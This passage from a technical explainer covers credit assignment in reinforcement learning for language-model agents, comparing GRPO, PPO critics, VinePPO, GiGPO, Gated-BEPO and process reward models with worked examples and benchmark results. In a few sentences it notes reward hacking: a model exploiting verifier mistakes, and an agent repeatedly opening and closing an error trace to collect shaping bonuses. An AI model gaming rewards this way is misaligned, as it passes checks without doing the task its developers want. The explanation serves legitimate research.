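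A rule for scoring steps can be wrong in a way that more data won't correct. If it favours short searches, even a million attempts will teach the model to search too little. The error in an outcome reward is mostly random, so averaging over more attempts reduces it. The essay concludes that unbiased methods should do better as developers spend more on training. But on a fixed budget, a slightly biased estimate with much less noise could still be the better choice. The conclusion also depends on the verifier being right, and a model can exploit the verifier's mistakes.

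### From the policy gradient to GRPO

The policy gradient needs an estimated advantage for every output. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward at each token, and uses those predictions to estimate the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, points out that the critic is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

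DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with an average reward. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task and receives rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. Their mean, $\mu$, estimates the value at the start of the task, so $R_i - \mu$ estimates how much better attempt $i$ went than usual.

A baseline is only safe if it doesn't depend on the output being scored, and $\mu$ includes $R_i$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this does no harm. If $b_i$ is the mean reward of the other attempts, then

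$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Using the group mean is therefore the same as using the other attempts as the baseline and taking slightly smaller training steps. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token that the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$.

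The attempts usually come from a slightly older version of the model, because generating them is slow and developers often make several updates from one batch. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the older one, and $n_i$ for the number of tokens the model wrote. Training maximises the average, over many tasks, of

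$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

At the first update the ratio is 1, and the gradient is the policy gradient with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, apart from the division by length. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes that token's contribution to this gradient. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Dividing by $n_i$ gives each attempt the same total weight, so a token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as a token in a failed attempt of 1,000.

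DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 maths questions and scored them with a trained reward model. Training on these scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's result on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. In 2025 the company used GRPO with rewards for correct answers to train DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long chains of reasoning. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, one version, R1-Zero, trained on 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Each attempt was a single written answer, with no environment to act in.

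Researchers disagree about the division by $\sigma$. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average direction that makes the successful attempts more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ for the same average over the failures. Ignoring clipping and the division by length, Bay and Yearick show that with rewards of 0 and 1, one task contributes

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. A task that the model solves 5 per cent of the time then has about 19 per cent of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with about 44 per cent with the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and maximises the plain average success rate $p$. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives more weight to progress on very hard and very easy tasks. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates,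 Bay and Yearick calculated that problems at the extremes of difficulty supply 13.9 per cent of the training signal without the division and 24.7 per cent with it.

### Scoring the four attempts

Attempts A and B repaired the failing test, and C and D did not. The mean reward is ½ and so is the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Actions that receive it |
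|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | opens the error trace, edits the right function |
| B | 1 | +1 | opens the error trace, edits the right function |
| C | 0 | −1 | opens the error trace, edits the wrong file |
| D | 0 | −1 | edits a file by guesswork |

C's sensible first action, opening the trace, gets the same penalty as its mistake. But A and B also opened the trace first, so across the group that action receives +1, +1 and −1. If we ignore the division by length, these add up to +1, so training makes opening the trace more likely.

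The size is also right. Before the division by $\sigma$, the three attempts that opened the trace have advantages of +½, +½ and −½, which average 1/6. Two of those three attempts succeeded, compared with half of all four, and 2/3 minus 1/2 is also 1/6. The group's results therefore give a correct estimate of the action's advantage, even though the credit in C was wrong.

This depends on which attempts were sampled. If the two successes had come from lucky guesses made without opening the trace, opening it would have received only C's penalty, and a single update would have made that useful action less likely.

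### Right on average, noisy in any one update

The same reasoning applies to any step of any task. Take an output $a_t$ in context $h_t$. The final reward also depends on everything that happens afterwards, but averaged over all of those continuations it equals $Q(h_t, a_t)$, the expected reward after that output. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

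Subtracting a suitable baseline leaves both sides unchanged. With enough attempts, one score per trajectory gives the same gradient as perfect knowledge of every action's advantage would. (This is exact for a plain reward minus a baseline. Dividing by $\sigma$ or by length, and clipping, change what the model optimises.)

The difficulty is how many attempts are enough. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and only one affects the result. The gradient estimate from one attempt is

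$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The step that matters supplies a useful push whose average size doesn't depend on $T$. The other steps supply nonzero pushes that average to zero over many attempts. These pushes are uncorrelated, so if they are of similar size, their sum typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Keeping the same ratio of signal to noise therefore takes a number of attempts proportional to $T$. A 100-step task needs about ten times as many attempts as a 10-step task, and if each attempt is also ten times as long, the total compute is about a hundred times higher. The increase is smaller when many steps affect the result, because more of the pushes then contribute to the signal.

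*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and concluded that a single reward or pass/fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. It found that researchers are responding by creating signals for individual steps, in both training and evaluation. One annotator sorted the papers, mostly by applying set rules, so the survey is better evidence of where the field is heading than of how fast the signal weakens. Zhang likewise calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories.

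### How much a pass or fail can teach

If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in one result, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A reward that records only success or failure provides an average of at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when the two outcomes are equally likely. At a 1 per cent success rate, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success then provides 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides about 0.014 bits.

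The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares rewarding only the final outcome with pretraining, where each token supplies perhaps 3 bits of information for most of the run. A reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens supplies at most 1 bit in total. For an agent on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the essay's figure is a million tokens per attempt, which is a guess. If so, reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

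These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit of information about whether the agent succeeded may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. The essay acknowledges both points and suggests that the main drawback is probably that models improve greatly at the tasks they practise but little at others.

If outcome rewards carry so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to store it. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the entire model. This fits the low estimate and suggests that a few hundred thousand bits can be enough to improve a model that has already learned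 a lot from pretraining.

GRPO loses even this small signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the group teaches nothing. For independent attempts with success rate $p$, the probability of a uniform group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance of a uniform group | Average attempts per mixed group |
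|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% | 104 |

Making more attempts per task helps, but slowly. Even with DeepSeek's 64 attempts, a task with a 1 per cent success rate would produce only failures 53 per cent of the time. Very easy tasks often produce only successes, which also teach the model nothing. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Maths answers take relatively little compute to generate, but Zhang reports 131,000 tokens per attempt for one software-engineering set-up. At that length, eight failures would use about a million tokens and leave the model unchanged.

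### The echo trap

Outcome training can also make an agent worse after it has been improving. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options that have names such as Teacher and Engineer and uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid, where a bad push may be impossible to undo, and in Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice. The models had 0.5 billion parameters for these three tasks and 3 billion for the fourth, WebShop. Each round of training used 8 starting situations and 16 attempts at each, with at most five turns per attempt. Runs lasted 100 to 200 rounds and used either GRPO or PPO.

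On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Early in the Bandit runs, they wrote varied thoughts about what each option's name suggested and which option might give a higher reward. Later they repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this an echo trap. This may be because outcome reward reinforces whatever phrasing appears in successful attempts, whether or not it helped. The attempts then become more alike, which leaves fewer differences between them to learn from.

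The spread of rewards within a group often changed before the scores did. In one Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until step 90. Spikes in the gradient came later, and runs seldom recovered from them. A narrow spread doesn't always mean trouble, though, because a model that has mastered a task also gets uniform rewards.

The remedy was to train only on the starting situations where rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75 per cent delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The benefit was modest with GRPO. WebShop training didn't collapse even without filtering, probably because the model was already fairly good at the task. The trap is therefore a clear risk for very small models playing simple games, but these experiments give little evidence of how often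 it occurs in large ones.

Thoughts also got shorter, with the average length in Sokoban falling from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained without thoughts did almost as well there, solving 20.7 per cent of puzzles compared with 21.5 per cent for the model trained with them. Some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent thoughts. An outcome reward does not preserve careful thinking when guessing succeeds about as often.

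### Choosing tasks and attempts

Developers can avoid much of the waste by choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves. Before reinforcement learning, Meituan's engineers measured how often their model passed each task and removed those that were trivial or far too hard. They began training with easier tasks and those that taught reusable skills, such as basic tool calls, then moved to tasks that combined those skills. They report that this order raised the overall pass rate, especially on the hardest tasks.

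They also changed the number of attempts per task as the model improved. In training across many environments, they entered tasks with low pass rates several times in the same batch, as separate groups, and computed advantages within each group. This makes at least one success more likely. Bay and Yearick's calculations support giving hard tasks more attempts. A task with a 50 per cent success rate needs a group of 11 attempts to get 95 per cent of the average update that a very large group would give, while one with a 5 per cent success rate needs 69.

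If the total number of attempts is fixed, more attempts per task means fewer tasks. When Wang and colleagues held the batch size constant in Sokoban, training with 4 attempts per starting situation gave better results on unfamiliar versions of the game than training with 32. On puzzles with new symbols, for example, the success rate was 25.4 per cent with 4 attempts and 20.2 per cent with 32.

Some uniform groups will appear anyway, because a pass rate measured beforehand is an estimate and changes during training. A recipe called DAPO discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO for maths, writes this rule as a constraint that each group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Discarding uniform groups keeps them from diluting an update, but it doesn't recover the compute used to generate them.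 At a 1 per cent success rate, the model needs about 104 attempts on average to produce one mixed group of eight.

### Partial scores

Another way to get contrasts from hard tasks is to grade the result on a scale. An agent that makes nine of ten tests pass could receive 0.9 instead of 0. The score still depends only on the result, but one failure can now score higher than another, and the score can carry more than one bit of information.

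SWE-RL, a method for training coding models, uses a simple rule that rewards a model for how closely its code change matches the one that solved the problem. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that a model trained this way solved 41.0 per cent of a human-checked version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, which was then the best result for a medium-sized model. The rule takes little compute because it doesn't run the code. But this also makes it a less reliable measure of what the developer wants, since a correct repair can look very different from the recorded one, and a change with one wrong character can look almost identical.

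Partial scores also interact badly with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, with seven scoring 0.10 and one scoring 0.12. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the differences, so the 0.12 attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and is reinforced as strongly as if it had been the only one to succeed. Dropping the division avoids this but gives hard tasks less weight.

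### Thousands of checked environments

Outcome reward works only on tasks whose results a verifier can judge, so developers have tried to build such tasks in bulk. In Meituan's pipeline, models take a short description of a domain and write the tools, the databases behind them and the code that connects the two. More than 95 per cent of the designs became working tools. The engineers built tens of thousands of environments in over 20 domains, each with at least 20 tools, and wrote a set of success criteria for every task.

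A mistake in an environment can cause a wrong reward. If a new tool depends on a database record that doesn't exist, a correct series of calls may fail, and training will penalise those calls. So the engineers added a tool only when everything it depended on was already in place. They also checked repeatedly that the criteria accepted any valid solution and rejected incomplete ones.

Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments at once on roughly 400 machines. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the system started each update without waiting for the slowest. This made training two to four times faster than synchronous training, but it meant that some attempts came from older versions of the model. Using older attempts can affect learning: Wang and colleagues found that their agents learned faster and generalised better from fresh attempts than from batches reused for five or ten updates.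 Meituan therefore limited how old the attempts could be, which left some hardware idle.

The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole trajectory instead of each token's. Like GRPO, it gave each trajectory a single advantage based on its group. The engineers averaged results over four attempts per task on τ²-Bench and on VitaBench, another test of tool use. They also made noisy versions of the tests, in which users were less clear and tools sometimes failed or returned partial results.

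| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning in clean environments | After reinforcement learning with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

These gains show that training mainly on outcomes can work for long tasks with many tool calls, at least for a very large model already trained on agent data. They don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the engineers also trained the model to judge its own attempts when progress stalled, and they published no comparison run using step-level credit in the same environments.

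Training without faults added 8.3 points on the standard τ²-Bench but only 3.4 on the noisy version. The engineers then introduced faults gradually during training. They kept every task solvable, because otherwise the agent would be penalised for correct actions when a tool was broken beyond repair.

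## Estimating each step's effect on the chance of success

An outcome reward penalises opening the error trace in attempt C, even though the same action led to a pass in A and B. Such mistakes average out over many attempts, but a long task may need a very large number of attempts. Many researchers therefore try to credit each step with the resulting change in expected reward.

All four attempts start at S1 and two succeed, so $V(S1) = 1/2$. Two of the three that reach S2 succeed, so $V(S2) = 2/3$. Suppose for now that these rates are the true chances of success. Opening the trace raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so it gets a credit of +1/6 in A, B and C. The right edit raises the chance from 2/3 to 1 and gets +1/3. C's edit lowers it from 2/3 to 0 and gets −2/3, while D's guess lowers it from 1/2 to 0 and gets −1/2.

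This kind of credit doesn't require anyone to decide whether a step is correct, which is often unclear for an agent. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from web browsing. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back and lose only a step or two, so the click lowers the expected reward only slightly. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move in the wrong direction but earns credit because it raises the expected reward.

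### The credits add up to the outcome

Write $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ for the states before each of the $T$ steps, and $s_{T+1}$ for the end of the attempt. Once the attempt is over, its expected reward is simply the reward it received, so $V(s_{T+1}) = R$. If step $t$ gets the credit $c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = [V(s_2) - V(s_1)] + [V(s_3) - V(s_2)] + \cdots + [R - V(s_T)] = R - V(s_1)$$

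Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For attempt C, the sum is 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2, which equals its reward of 0 minus $V(S1)$.

Before dividing by $\sigma$, GRPO gives every step an estimate of this whole total. Value-difference credit splits the total among the steps, so a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets zero credit and adds no noise to the update. In a 100-step task where only one step changes the chance of success, exact values would remove the noise from the other 99.

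The value difference equals the advantage only when the environment's reply is predictable. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, can treat the two as equal because their models write maths solutions, where each token simply extends the text. An agent's environment can add luck:

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = A(s_t, a_t) + [V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of luck. If a sensible request happens to time out, the expected reward falls and the request gets negative credit. The term averages to zero over many uses of the same action in the same state, so the credit is still right on average.

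### Reward shaping

The same cancellation underlies an older technique, potential-based reward shaping. A developer chooses a function $\Phi$ that scores states, and adds a bonus to the reward for each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that these bonuses don't change which policy is best. If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$, which the agent cannot influence. If $\Phi = V$, the shaped rewards equal the value-difference credits.

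*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models, which score intermediate steps, as a direct application of this theorem. This overstates the link, because the guarantee covers only bonuses that are differences. If a developer gave the agent a bonus of 2/3 every time it arrived in S2, the agent could repeatedly open and close the trace, receiving 2/3 at each opening without repairing anything. When the bonuses are differences, closing the trace subtracts the 1/6 that opening it added.

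### How far to trust the estimate

In practice, nobody knows $V$, so the training program uses an estimate, $\hat{V}$. The credits add up to $R - \hat{V}(s_1)$ however bad the intermediate estimates are, so a correct total doesn't show that each step got the right share. If the estimate for S2 were 1/3 instead of 2/3, opening the trace would get −1/6 and training would discourage it. A's edit would get +2/3, and A's total would still be +1/2.

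One safeguard is to let later changes in value count towards earlier steps. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced, does this with

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, usually zero until the last step, and $\hat{V}$ is zero after the end. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, a step's credit is the immediate change in estimated value, which has little noise but inherits any error in the estimate. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the sum cancels to $R - \hat{V}(s_t)$, the actual result minus a baseline. This is right on average, but it includes the noise from every later step.

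With the wrong value of 1/3 for S2 and $\lambda = 0.95$, opening the trace gets about +0.47 in A and B and −0.48 in C. The average is 0.15, close to the true 1/6, so the later results have nearly corrected the mistake. However, C's sensible first action is penalized again. The methods below make this trade-off differently because each obtains $\hat{V}$ from a different source.

### Learned critics

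The traditional source is a critic, the second network that PPO trains alongside the model. It learns from the results of the attempts by minimising

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{V}_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onward. The best prediction for a state is the average result of the attempts that passed through it, which is 2/3 for S2. A critic can also produce estimates for states it has never encountered. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory at 112 gigabytes.

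They also found that critics can be poor at judging how much each step helps. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, and treated the average result of 256 fresh continuations from each intermediate point as that point's true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose only gradually, to 65 per cent. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one barely more often than chance for most of the training.

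The critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in results across the tasks, so it looked well trained by a common measure. A critic can probably do that by telling easy problems from hard ones, but assigning credit depends on much smaller differences between one step and the next. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, while later ones are too varied for the critic to have memorised.

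An agent's critic makes fewer estimates if it scores whole messages instead of tokens. *ArCHer* (2024) does this with two models, one that estimates $Q$ for a complete message and one that estimates $V$ for the situation before it. It trains them with temporal-difference updates, which typically use the reward at one step plus the estimated value of the next situation as the target for $Q$. The policy still writes one token at a time. When it finishes a message, the message's estimated advantage serves as the reward, as a preference score would for a chatbot's single response. The method's weakness is that errors can spread, because each estimate is trained on another estimate.

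Whether a critic beats GRPO's plain group average seems to depend on the model. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, on ALFWorld. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO solved 54.4 per cent of tasks and GRPO solved 72.8 per cent. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4 per cent to GRPO's 77.6, but that gap is smaller than the spread between GRPO's own training runs.

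### Fresh continuations from an intermediate point

VinePPO replaces the critic with more attempts. The model continues from an intermediate point $K$ times, giving continuations $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_K$, and the program averages their rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{R(\eta_1) + \cdots + R(\eta_K)}{K}$$

A step's advantage is then $\delta_t$ from the GAE formula, with these averages as $\hat{V}$ and no discounting. The policy gradient stays correct on average for any $K$, even 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues usually set $K$ to 9 and gave all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage. They didn't train on the continuations because they hadn't estimated advantages for the steps inside them.

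Nine continuations give only a rough estimate. The typical error for opening the trace would be about 0.23, which is larger than the true credit of 1/6. But these errors are random, so they tend to cancel over many attempts, while a critic may make the same mistake every time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on competition mathematics and school word problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It scored higher than PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Each update took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. Raising $K$ from 1 to 9 made the smaller model more accurate and shortened the total training time. Most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success, so there was plenty of noise for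 the method to remove.

This takes much more computation for an agent. In an attempt with 64 turns, a continuation from a typical turn would run for about half an attempt. Assigning credit within that one attempt by running nine continuations from every turn would therefore take as many steps as about 290 full attempts.

Tree methods reduce this computation by letting attempts share their early steps. The model branches at selected points, and the value of each point is the average result of the branches below it. Developers can also train on the branches. However, the program has to decide where to branch as results come in, which makes it harder to run thousands of attempts in parallel. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses independent attempts instead of tree search for this reason.

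Continuations also have to start from the right state. For a maths solution, giving the model the text so far is usually enough. For an agent, the text restores the model's context but not the files it edited or the items in its shopping basket. Zhang distinguishes three operations that researchers can confuse: feeding the text back in, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring a saved copy of the environment. Comparing two actions gives an unbiased estimate of their difference if both start from the same full state and everything afterwards follows the same rules, including the policy, the step limit and the verifier. Zhang also recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance. A developer can usually restore a coding sandbox from a copy but can't undo an email the agent has sent.

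A developer could credit a thought separately from its action by starting another set of continuations from the point between them. Most methods for agents avoid the extra computation and give the whole step one credit, so a muddled thought before a good command is reinforced along with the command.

### Attempts that pass through the same state

Sometimes the necessary comparison already exists in the attempts. Feng and colleagues' method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), collects all the steps that start from the same state, $\tilde{s}$, in any attempt at the same task. It computes the discounted return of each step and compares it with the others in the group:

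$$R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k^{(i)}, \qquad A^S(a_t^{(i)}) = \frac{R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}(\tilde{s})}{F_{\text{norm}}(\tilde{s})}$$

The mean covers all returns in the group for $\tilde{s}$, and $F_{\text{norm}}$ is either their standard deviation or 1. The final advantage is $A^E + \omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the usual score for the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.

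All four attempts pass through S1, with undiscounted returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so this grouping gives the same step scores there as GRPO. Three pass through S2, with undiscounted returns of 1, 1 and 0, which have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.47.

| Action | GRPO | Same-state score, $A^S$ | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B open the trace | +1 | +1 | +1/6 |
| A and B edit the right function | +1 | +0.71 | +1/3 |
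| C opens the trace | −1 | −1 | +1/6 |
| C edits the wrong file | −1 | −1.41 | −2/3 |
| D edits by guesswork | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |

C's first action still gets −1, because the method scores each action by its own attempt's return and C's return is 0. The method improves the baseline by comparing C's edit with the success rate from S2, which is higher than the rate from the start, so the mistake gets a larger penalty. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is GAE with $\lambda = 1$ and the group's average as $\hat{V}$, so the noise from later steps remains.

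Discounting allows finer distinctions between actions within a successful attempt. In an example from WebShop, an agent on a page of search results clicks the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back and clicks the first, which is right. Without discounting, both clicks get the same return. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the wrong click gets about 10 per cent less than the right one because it came two steps earlier. But discounting can't give any credit to C's first action, because a reward of 0 is still 0 after any discount.

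Feng and colleagues trained Qwen models with eight attempts per task. The version that divides by the standard deviation beat GRPO by 13 to 14 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 8 on WebShop. Removing either part of the advantage made the results worse. Grouping and computing the step scores took about half a second per update, compared with six minutes for everything else.

Those gains depend on states repeating. More than 65 per cent of distinct states in the ALFWorld runs appeared at least twice. Early in training, this was partly because agents got stuck in loops, and later because all eight attempts followed much the same route. A coding agent probably repeats states less often, since two attempts that make different edits have different files from then on. If no states repeat, every step score is zero and only GRPO's signal is left. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping states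 that are merely similar, but leave that for later work.

### Values from a graph of attempts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated-BEPO*, use repeated states to estimate values instead of just comparing returns. They merge identical observations from a group of attempts into the nodes of a graph. Each node's value is the average, over all the recorded transitions out of it, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next node:

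$$V(s) = \frac{1}{|E(s)|}\sum_{(r, s') \in E(s)} [r + \gamma V(s')]$$

where $E(s)$ is the collection of those transitions. The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. On the four attempts, without discounting, it gives S2 a value of 2/3 and S1 a value of (3 × 2/3 + 0)/4 = 1/2. The immediate changes in value are then exactly the credits from the start of this section, including +1/6 for C's first action. The graph also pools information between routes. If a fifth attempt reached S2 some other way, its result would still improve the estimate of what opening the trace is worth.

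Yan and colleagues then apply GAE along each attempt, with $\lambda = 0.8$ by default. This brings back much of the blame on C's first action, which gets 1/6 − 0.8 × 2/3, or about −0.37. The default still helped in a test on WebShop, where the success rate was 64.6 per cent with $\lambda = 0$, 75.9 with 0.8 and 68.9 with 1. It probably helped because values from eight attempts are too rough to rely on alone.

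Errors also arise when different states produce the same observation. In ALFWorld, an agent at a cabinet may see the same description whether or not it is holding the mug it needs. A related method, GraphGPO, scores a state by its shortest recorded path to success, so if one attempt finished the task from the cabinet with the mug in hand, every visit to the cabinet looks close to success. According to Yan and colleagues, GraphGPO nearly failed to learn from ALFWorld's raw observations. It reached 92.7 per cent success when the observations also included details such as the agent's location and what it was carrying. Averages are less sensitive to this error. When Yan and colleagues replaced the average in their own formula with the maximum, success on ALFWorld fell from 90.4 to 65.4 per cent.

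Zhang proves more generally that if a record leaves out something that affected both the choice of action and the result, it may not even show whether the action helps or harms. Suppose technicians restart a server whenever a warning light is on and wait whenever it is off, and the server always ends up working. If their logs omit the light, they would look the same whether restarting always works and waiting fails when the light is on, or waiting always works and restarting breaks a healthy server. Similarly, the merged observation leaves out whether the agent remembers picking up the mug, which affects its choice at the cabinet.

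Yan and colleagues limit the damage with a gate that allows step credit only at states from which attempts moved to at least two different next states. At other states, the program uses only the outcome of the whole attempt. Where it uses step credit, it gives the outcome less weight. On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, outcome credit alone gave 62.5 per cent success. Adding step credit everywhere raised this to 66.4 per cent, adding the gate to 73.8, and giving the outcome less weight to 75.9. These figures come from a single training seed.

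The main comparison uses three training seeds and includes HGPO, which groups steps by their recent history as well as their current state. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
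| HGPO | 90.5 | 91.8 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Gated-BEPO | 93.2 | 94.7 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

The figures for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are identical to those Feng and colleagues published, so Yan and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Small differences in set-up could therefore account for part of the gap. Both benchmarks also suit these methods unusually well, because they offer short lists of actions and many repeated pages and rooms. Controlled tests that give each method the same amount of compute are better evidence of whether step credit is worth using.

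### Process reward models for agents

A process reward model carries estimates over to steps that no earlier attempt contained. Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, starts by letting the policy attempt each task many times. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it averages the returns of all the attempts in which the agent took that action there:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{i \in G(s,a)} \sum_{k=t_i}^{T_i-1} \gamma^{k-t_i}\, r_k^{(i)}$$

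$G(s,a)$ is the set of those attempts, and attempt $i$ takes the action at step $t_i$. Without discounting, opening the trace gets 2/3 in all three attempts, D's guess gets 0, the right edit gets 1 and the wrong edit gets 0. C's first action therefore doesn't suffer for what happened next. A language model with parameters $\phi$ then learns to predict these numbers by minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\hat{Q})\log(1-q) + \hat{Q}\log q\right]$$

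where $q$ is the model's prediction for that action in that state. Finally, the policy trains to choose actions with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version. The whole cycle then repeats with fresh attempts. The quantity is the same one that a critic estimates, but the process reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and it can also choose among candidate actions when the agent is in use.

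Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model solved 64.9 per cent of unfamiliar tasks after imitation, then 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 per cent after three successive rounds of training. Choosing the best of 16 candidates at every step raised the last figure to 91.0 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, solved 76.1 per cent with prompting alone. The baselines didn't include a similar model trained directly on the outcome reward, so the results don't show how much the step scores contributed.

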